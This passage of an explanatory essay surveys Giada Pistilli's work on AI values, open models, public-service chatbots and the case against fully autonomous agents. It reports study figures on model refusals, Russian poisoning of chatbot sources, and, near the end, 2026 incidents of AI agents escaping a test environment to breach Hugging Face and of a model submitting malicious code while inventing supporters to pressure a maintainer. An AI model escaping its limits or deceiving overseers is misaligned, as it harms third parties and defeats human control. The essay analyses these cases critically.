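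Pistilli and colleagues counted 351 refusals, of which Qwen accounted for 257, Mistral for 48 and Command-R for only 8. LGBTQI rights produced the most refusals (110) and surrogacy the fewest (3), and the researchers take such counts as a sign of which topics are more sensitive. But the number of statements varied widely by topic. Refusals made up about 5 to 6 per cent of answers on each of the four larger topics, so apart from surrogacy, the subject made little difference to the refusal rate. Qwen's English refusals most often mentioned a lack of real-time information, which has little to do with values, while Llama's referred to responses that would perpetuate something harmful.

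The evidence for an effect of language is more convincing, because the statements were the same in both languages. The models refused the German statements 77 times in English translation and only 29 times in German. They could therefore answer a German speaker but refuse an English speaker who asked the same thing.

The models also disagreed. One statement, from the far-right German party AfD, demanded an end to the "legal and social privilege" of Turkish citizens in Germany. Command-R labelled it false, Llama labelled it true, and Gemma labelled it "highly controversial and inappropriate". Some of this may come from the question, since a demand can't strictly be true or false and each model had to pick which part of it to assess. Other differences came from assumptions about which country a statement applied to. When a statement described who is a child's legal parent after a surrogate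 birth, Command-R accepted it, mentioning the UK as an example, and Mistral replied that the law varies.

Pistilli told TechCrunch in June 2024 that, as a user, she "would want to be aware of the inherent cultural-based variations" in these models. She was asking only for disclosure, which is consistent with her doubts about debiasing.

Developers have since replaced all the models in both studies several times. Newer chatbots still differ in their leanings. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) summarised a *Washington Post* analysis in which many models leaned clearly one way on controversial issues. ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini offered perspectives from both left and right. Those are American categories, but a study covered by PsyPost compared models from several regions by their opinions of public figures. Chinese models tended to favour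 people associated with state stability and were more critical of dissidents, while models from Arabic-speaking countries often preferred advocates of free markets. Asking the same model in Chinese instead of English often changed its leaning.

A model's national origin doesn't fully explain its biases. *Do language models favor their home countries?* audited four leading models and found that DeepSeek, a Chinese one, favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly. GPT-3 leaned towards American values, but a user who wants to avoid one country's outlook can now easily choose a model that leans towards another's.

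### Pluralism and basic rights

If no set of values is better than another, it is hard to object when a group's values conflict with the basic rights of its own members. Suppose a developer tries to respect a country's values by fitting a chatbot to majority opinion, and most people there condemn homosexuality. A gay teenager in that country would then hear the same condemnation from the chatbot.

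Pistilli doesn't reason this way in practice. In the same podcast episode, she criticised what she described as the French interpretation of secularism for pushing Muslim women to the margins of the feminist movement. She judged a national value by its effect on the people it excluded. CIVICS also sets limits, because its annotators based their labels on human rights documents, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and, for LGBTQI rights, the Yogyakarta Principles. That choice is defensible but not neutral, since legal experts wrote the Yogyakarta Principles and no treaty binds states to them. Pistilli and colleagues also disclose that all five annotators were white and lived in the United States, the UK or the EU.

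Her podcast wording is closer to relativism, which denies that any values are right or wrong across cultures, than to pluralism as philosophers usually understand it. A pluralist can think that liberty and equality are both real goods that can't be measured on a single scale, and still think that torture is wrong everywhere. For AI, this kind of pluralism would mean a minimum set of rights that no local majority can override, with room for disagreement beyond those rights.

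But rights can conflict. Salobir, who shared the Paris session with Pistilli, recalled that Canadian women's groups had split over a law penalising prostitution, depending on whether they put dignity or freedom first. Both sides appealed to women's rights, so a chatbot that adopted one position would be taking sides among people who accept human rights. It would do better in this case to set out both positions.

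Pistilli also said at the hearing that people with different views of the world can still agree on an AI system if its purpose is precise enough. This is plausible for a chatbot that explains how to renew a parking permit, but the idea helps much less with general-purpose assistants, which people consult on anything from tax to abortion.

### Ethical charters

Pistilli's practical tool for reaching agreement is an ethical charter, a written statement of the values a project commits to. She told the hearing that people often see a charter as the end of a project, when it is usually the beginning. Writing one makes implicit aims explicit. Participants may seek consensus, or at least give everyone the same time to speak, because "transparency" can mean one thing to an engineer and another to a lawyer. After six months or a year, they should ask whether the values still hold and change them if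 necessary. She said that values are worth nothing if the participants can't apply them.

She was drawing on her work at BigScience, where she led the drafting of the charter. The project's model, BLOOM, had 176 billion parameters and covered 46 languages, including Catalan and several from sub-Saharan Africa. Pistilli also used BLOOM and its dataset, ROOTS, as a case study in her École polytechnique keynote.

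BigScience linked its charter, which set out the project's values, to a responsible AI licence and technical documentation. The licence turned some of these values into legal restrictions on the use of its model, BLOOM. The documentation, which included a model card (a standard description of a model), explained to developers what BLOOM was for and where it might fail. For example, concern about harm led to a licence clause against using BLOOM for medical advice and a model card warning against high-stakes uses. Pistilli compared the charter to the roots of a tree from which the rest grows.

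Critics say companies use charters for ethics-washing, to look responsible without changing what they do. Pistilli has accused industry of the same thing, and at the hearing she warned of both ethics-washing and "ethics shopping", which suggests picking whichever principles suit. Her answer is to connect the charter to practice. The BigScience arrangement does this better than a page of principles, because a licence gives the licensor grounds to act against a user who breaks it. Enforcement is still difficult, because anyone can download BLOOM and run it privately, and the project cannot see what they do with it.

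Her advice to revise charters also carries a risk, because an organisation can use a review to drop a commitment that has become expensive. Publishing each change with its reasons and letting outsiders join the review would make this harder. BigScience was a research project with no product to sell, so its charter was never tested the way a company's is when a profitable customer asks for something the charter forbids.

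## Open-source AI, automated services and autonomous agents

The makers of open-source AI models such as BLOOM have little control over how people use them. Pistilli supports openness, so she has had to say who is responsible for what happens after a release. She told the Paris hearing that people imagine open source as something thrown into the wild that nobody is responsible for any more, and that this wasn't Hugging Face's philosophy. She also raises the question of responsibility when she discusses chatbots in public services and AI agents.

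### Ethical openness

Pistilli called her employer's approach "ouverture éthique", or ethical openness. Developers share models and data, but how freely depends on the risk. She said in the Ville de Paris record that a chatbot for after-sales service doesn't raise the same ethical questions as one that interprets medical diagnoses. She added that a platform amplifies what it hosts, so it can't host just anything.

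Her main example was again the toxic-language detector, whose training data could equally be used to train a bot to write abuse. The detector itself only scores texts, but it also carries a less obvious risk, because someone could have another model generate thousands of messages and keep the ones the detector scores as most toxic.

The strictest safeguard, which she described to Orange in 2023, is to keep such a model private. At the hearing she described milder ones. The owner of a risky model can ask users for personal details before giving them access, to trace who uses it and how. For image generators, Hugging Face had built a second model that checked images for violence or child sexual abuse and replaced them with a black image if it found any. She also mentioned watermarks, either in the metadata or in a form that only machines can detect. Hugging Face gave computing power to teams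 working on them. She said Photoshop already made fakes possible, but now people can ask for them in ordinary language and produce them in bulk.

Private hosting is the only one of these measures that prevents copying, but it also keeps the detector from a small forum that needs one. The other measures weaken once someone has downloaded the weights, the numbers a model has learned in training. That person can remove a filter, retrain the model and pass it on without asking recipients for their names. Stable Diffusion's public code came with an image filter, and people who ran the model on their own computers could switch it off. Gastineau (2024), in *Giada Pistilli, vigie de l'IA*, gives a charming example of the same freedom in MonadGPT, a chatbot that someone trained on seventeenth-century archives and that converses only in the language of the period.

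Supporters of open source reply that closed models concentrate power and are hard for outsiders to study. Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025) presents open development as a counterweight to a few powerful organizations, since outsiders can check how a system behaves and a company can't quietly trade privacy for profit. Pistilli told the hearing that universities lack the money for large experiments, so the big technical advances now come from industry, and that this made an open-source alternative interesting. Her own CIVICS study supports the case for openness. It compared models that anyone could download, so other researchers can repeat it even after the developers release newer versions.

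Openness also gives control to customers, which is part of its commercial appeal. Euronews' *Mistral publie son dernier modèle d'IA, donnant aux sociétés plus de contrôle* (2026) presents the latest downloadable model from Pistilli's current employer as a way for companies to control their own cybersecurity. But customers who control a model also take over much of the responsibility for it, and some customers will be less careful than the developer.

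Ethical openness makes most sense as a rule for decisions before release, because a company can't recall a model that people have already copied. When the risk is unclear, this is a good reason to start with restricted access and widen it gradually. Éric Salobir took a similar view at the hearing, citing Mitchell Baker of Mozilla, a long-standing advocate of open source who still sees room for proprietary models, depending on the use.

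### Moderation and tolerance

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would loosen moderation on its social networks. According to UNIS Vienna, a United Nations information service, Meta was limiting automated moderation to the most severe violations, such as those relating to terrorism. Pistilli, who has worked on what Hugging Face should host, responded in Tech Policy Press with Karl Popper's paradox of tolerance. *The First Amendment as an Insufficient Solution to the Paradox of Tolerance* (Vidyarthi, 2026) traces the paradox to 1945, when Popper wrote that a tolerant society should claim the right to suppress the intolerant, even by force. On a social network, unchecked abuse can drive out the people it targets, leaving them less free to speak.

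Many writers dislike this use of Popper. Mounk, in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, calls it "just plain wrong" to invoke the paradox to justify restrictions on free speech. Popper's text partly supports him. Popper thought suppression would be unwise as long as rational argument and public opinion could keep intolerant ideas in check, and he was most worried about people who answer arguments with fists or pistols. An insulting post doesn't usually meet that standard. But deleting a post is much milder than the force Popper had in mind, and its author can publish elsewhere. The paradox gives a platform a reason to have limits but doesn't help much in deciding where to set them.

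Moderation can also harm the people it is supposed to protect, so a platform is responsible for what it removes as well as what it leaves up. EFF, the American digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, and pointed to reports that it had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. EFF later expressed concern about Meta's new rules on hateful conduct. The toxic-language detector may also flag people who use a word about themselves if it learns that the word often appears in insults.

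### The chatbot in Dax

The Paris hearing took place a day after an announcement about Albert, the French state's AI system for public services, and Pistilli said the timing made her smile. She said that in her experience, feedback on chatbots for citizens hadn't been very positive, because people took too little account of the impact of errors.

Pistilli drew on the experiment around Dax. She said a chatbot usually needs adapting to its users, though people often think they can just plug it in. Local staff needed training and had extra work at the start, because they had to deal with residents' questions and refine what the chatbot was supposed to know. Some public services weren't communicating with one another, and she warned that technology helps nobody if it only adds another layer of complexity.

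Residents and officials also used words differently. Pistilli's example was "compétences", which in French local government normally means the matters an authority is legally responsible for, but in everyday speech means skills. She wanted authorities to ask staff and residents whether they wanted a chatbot before starting, and she expected useful applications to be rare.

She gave no figures for errors, costs or satisfaction, so her account of Dax is one practitioner's experience, from before ChatGPT. Most chatbots of that period matched questions to prepared answers. A current language model would probably cope better with the two meanings of "compétences", but somebody would still have to keep its information correct. Salobir was more hopeful about Albert. He thought it could help an official tell residents what they were entitled to, and spare the official the embarrassment of searching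 Google in front of them. An official who knows the service can also catch a mistake before it reaches the resident, which isn't possible when a chatbot talks directly to the public.

Pistilli warned against using automation as an excuse. Speaking as an Italian, she said that foreigners often think of France as the country of "it's not possible", and that AI shouldn't add to the rigidity. She imagined an official telling someone that the reason they can't have their benefits is "la machine" (the machine), not the official. If the purpose is to shift responsibility, she said, the system isn't suitable. This matters more for a council than for a shop because, as Salobir pointed out, citizens have no choice of provider. Someone who loses a benefit needs an official with the power to examine the case and reverse the decision. Even a chatbot that makes no decisions can do similar harm if it wrongly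 tells a resident that there is no point in applying.

### Errors, search and disinformation

Pistilli told the hearing that a mistake about the swimming pool's timetable doesn't have the same consequences as one about voting hours. A swimmer can come back the next day, but a voter who arrives after the polls close can't vote. A council therefore can't judge whether a chatbot is good enough from its overall accuracy, since one wrong answer in a thousand may be acceptable for pool times but not for voting hours.

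Pistilli recommended less generation and more reliance on specified data to limit hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, where the system looks up passages in a chosen set of documents and bases its answer on them. This makes invention less likely, but the model can still misread a passage, and an outdated document, such as last year's timetable, will lead to a fluent but wrong answer.

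She had been blunter in 2023, when she told Orange that connecting a language model to a search engine was "highly problematic" because "there is nothing more inaccurate". She objected that such a system had no hierarchy of sources, so a scientific article might count for as much as a blog post by a processed food brand. She proposed "more closed system chatbots", meaning chatbots with tightly controlled content, which can still run on open-source models.

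A closed system suits a council, which knows which documents its answers should come from, but it can't replace a search engine, whose users ask about everything. Search results also put good and bad sources side by side, but readers can see where each one comes from, whereas a chatbot may blend them into a single paragraph. When the leading models of late 2026 face questions they can't answer correctly, some guess more than half the time and others only a few per cent of the time. These figures cover only those questions, not all the answers a model gives, but they show that her blanket judgement no longer fits every product.

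In April 2025, Pistilli told *The Washington Post* that most chatbots "can't reliably spot sophisticated propaganda". The article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, covered Russian efforts to seed the web with false stories for chatbots to pick up, and reported a test in which a third of the responses repeated the falsehoods. Lawfare describes the same tactic, with state-backed outlets imitating legitimate media, and says false claims in private chatbot conversations are hard to respond to because they leave almost no trace, unlike social network posts, which users can flag.

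Chatbots may also repeat propaganda when nobody has targeted them, because a false story may be the only one a search finds if reliable outlets haven't covered the subject. Tests based on known propaganda claims run into these gaps more often than ordinary users do, so a rate of one third probably overstates how often most people see propaganda. Blocking hostile websites won't help a chatbot that has no good source to use instead. Live search exposes chatbots to new falsehoods, as Pistilli warned, but it also lets them find corrections and recent changes, such as a polling station's new hours.

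### The case against fully autonomous agents

An AI agent can act on a mistake as well as repeat it. In February 2025, Pistilli and three colleagues at Hugging Face, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Sasha Luccioni, jointly argued that developers should not give agents complete freedom. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as software that can make plans to suit the context in an environment that isn't fully predictable. It distinguishes five levels of agent, according to how much the underlying model controls.

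| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which of several set paths to follow | How each path works |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | What functions the system carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
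| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, once it is running |

A council chatbot that sends each question to either the pool or the elections office is a router. If it kept searching records and filling in forms until it marked a resident's request complete, it would be a multi-step agent.

Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from research, company marketing, surveys and news reports, and grouped them under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency. They then considered how greater autonomy affects each value. They found that both benefits and risks could grow for efficiency and assistiveness, while more autonomy meant more risk for privacy, safety and security. On security, they argued that developers control the code an agent can use at the first four levels of autonomy, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders.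 An agent that writes its own code may get around such limits in ways developers didn't anticipate. Individually safe steps can also combine to cause harm.

They argue for human checks by citing a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. The example shows the value of an independent check, though the automation that caused the alarm was much simpler than a modern agent.

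Mitchell and colleagues accept semi-autonomous agents in principle if people keep some control, depending on the task and the kind of control. They ask for reliable ways to override agents and to verify that they stay within their limits. Their argument doesn't depend on machines having minds or intending harm, and they write that AI agents "are not known to have mental states".

The four also wrote about agents for *MIT Technology Review* in March 2025. Announcing the article on Bluesky, Pistilli called agents a "double-edged sword", a milder description than the paper's title. She also reposted a comment arguing that control over one's life is part of a good life, so giving up control to AI makes life worse by definition. A repost isn't necessarily an endorsement, and the same argument would imply that hiring an accountant makes life worse. People who hire one give up some control over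 their tax return but often gain time for things they care about more.

### Where the line falls

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that supporters of full autonomy think it could help explain human intelligence, compensate for human error, or lead to artificial general intelligence that helps with climate change and hunger. The four reply that even general intelligence should remain under some human control. They say they find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, but that is stronger than their own analysis supports. They also write that more autonomous agents might find solutions to environmental problems that people hadn't foreseen. For their conclusion, they need only the weaker claim that such benefits don't justify the risks, or that people can get most of them from agents they still control.

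The paper's definition of full autonomy is harder to defend because it is inconsistent. The introduction defines fully autonomous agents as systems that write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", but the table of levels mentions only creating and running new code. By the table's standard, the coding assistants that programmers use every day are fully autonomous. So are agents built with Hugging Face's own software, smolagents, which lets a model write its actions as code and run them. The table is itself adapted from a blog post about smolagents. Under the introduction's definition, these systems are acceptable as long as they stay within their limits. That definition is better, because the danger depends on what an agent can access. A program that writes code on an isolated computer may be safer than one that writes no code but has access to a bank account.

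CIANum, France's council on AI and digital technology, draws the line differently. Its 2026 report describes a scale on which "agentic workflows" alternate automated tasks with human validation. In its example, AI agents collect a bank customer's details, check their identity and prepare a credit decision, and a person then approves the whole. This scale relates more directly to responsibility, since it shows who gives final approval.

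### Agents in 2026

The argument was soon tested when Hugging Face disclosed, on 16 July 2026, that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Pistilli had by then left for Mistral. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events in the attack. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

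The agents had been taking a test in a supposedly isolated environment. Ann Dooms, a professor at VUB in Brussels, attributes their escape to poor scoring, weak isolation and exposed credentials. She argues that treating the agents as if they had intentions has shielded OpenAI's technical blunders from scrutiny. Pistilli warned the City of Paris about a benefits office using the same excuse.

According to the newsletter One Useful Thing, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The code needed approval from the project's human maintainer, so the model invented supporters to press the maintainer to accept it.

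These incidents support Mitchell and colleagues' central worry that an agent free to write and run code may get past the limits people set for it. They also reveal a weakness in a ban on developing fully autonomous agents. OpenAI meant its test to have limits, so a developer can end up running a fully autonomous agent without intending to build one. The paper's call for ways to verify that the limits hold would have been more useful here than the ban. But a few serious cases can't show how often agents go wrong, or that risk rises steadily from one level of autonomy to the next.

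Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI and used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from its logs. A cruder rule requiring a person to approve each step would have made that work take far longer. The paper doesn't require such approval, since people can control these agents by limiting what they can access.

Consumers have adopted agents quickly. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies were holding back agents that make purchases on their own, for fear that one might empty a bank account. By the end of 2026, companies were selling agents that browse, send email and buy things, and millions of people had set one up. Businesses use them too. In an interview with the roboticist Raja Chatila, Orange describes agents that negotiate prices for purchasing departments and sign contracts. The popularity of agents shows that people value the convenience,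 but it is poor evidence that the risk is small, because users rarely see the risks until something goes wrong.

Most of these products would count as semi-autonomous, and the paper accepts such agents if people keep some control. A customer who approves an agent's purchases from a phone while cooking dinner formally meets that condition but probably checks very little. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends that organisations make people responsible for overseeing agents only if they have the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. In Dax, the staff needed extra time to look after even a much simpler system.
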